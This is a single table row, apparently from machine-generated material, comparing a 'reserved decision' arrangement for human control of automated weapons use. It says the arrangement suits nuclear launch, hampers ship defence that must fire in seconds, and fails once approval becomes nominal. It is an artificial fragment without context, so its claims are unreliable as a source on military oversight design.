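| **Reserved decision** | Works for nuclear launch if a country can afford to wait, does harm on a ship with seconds to fire | Works as a way back, fails once approval is nominal |
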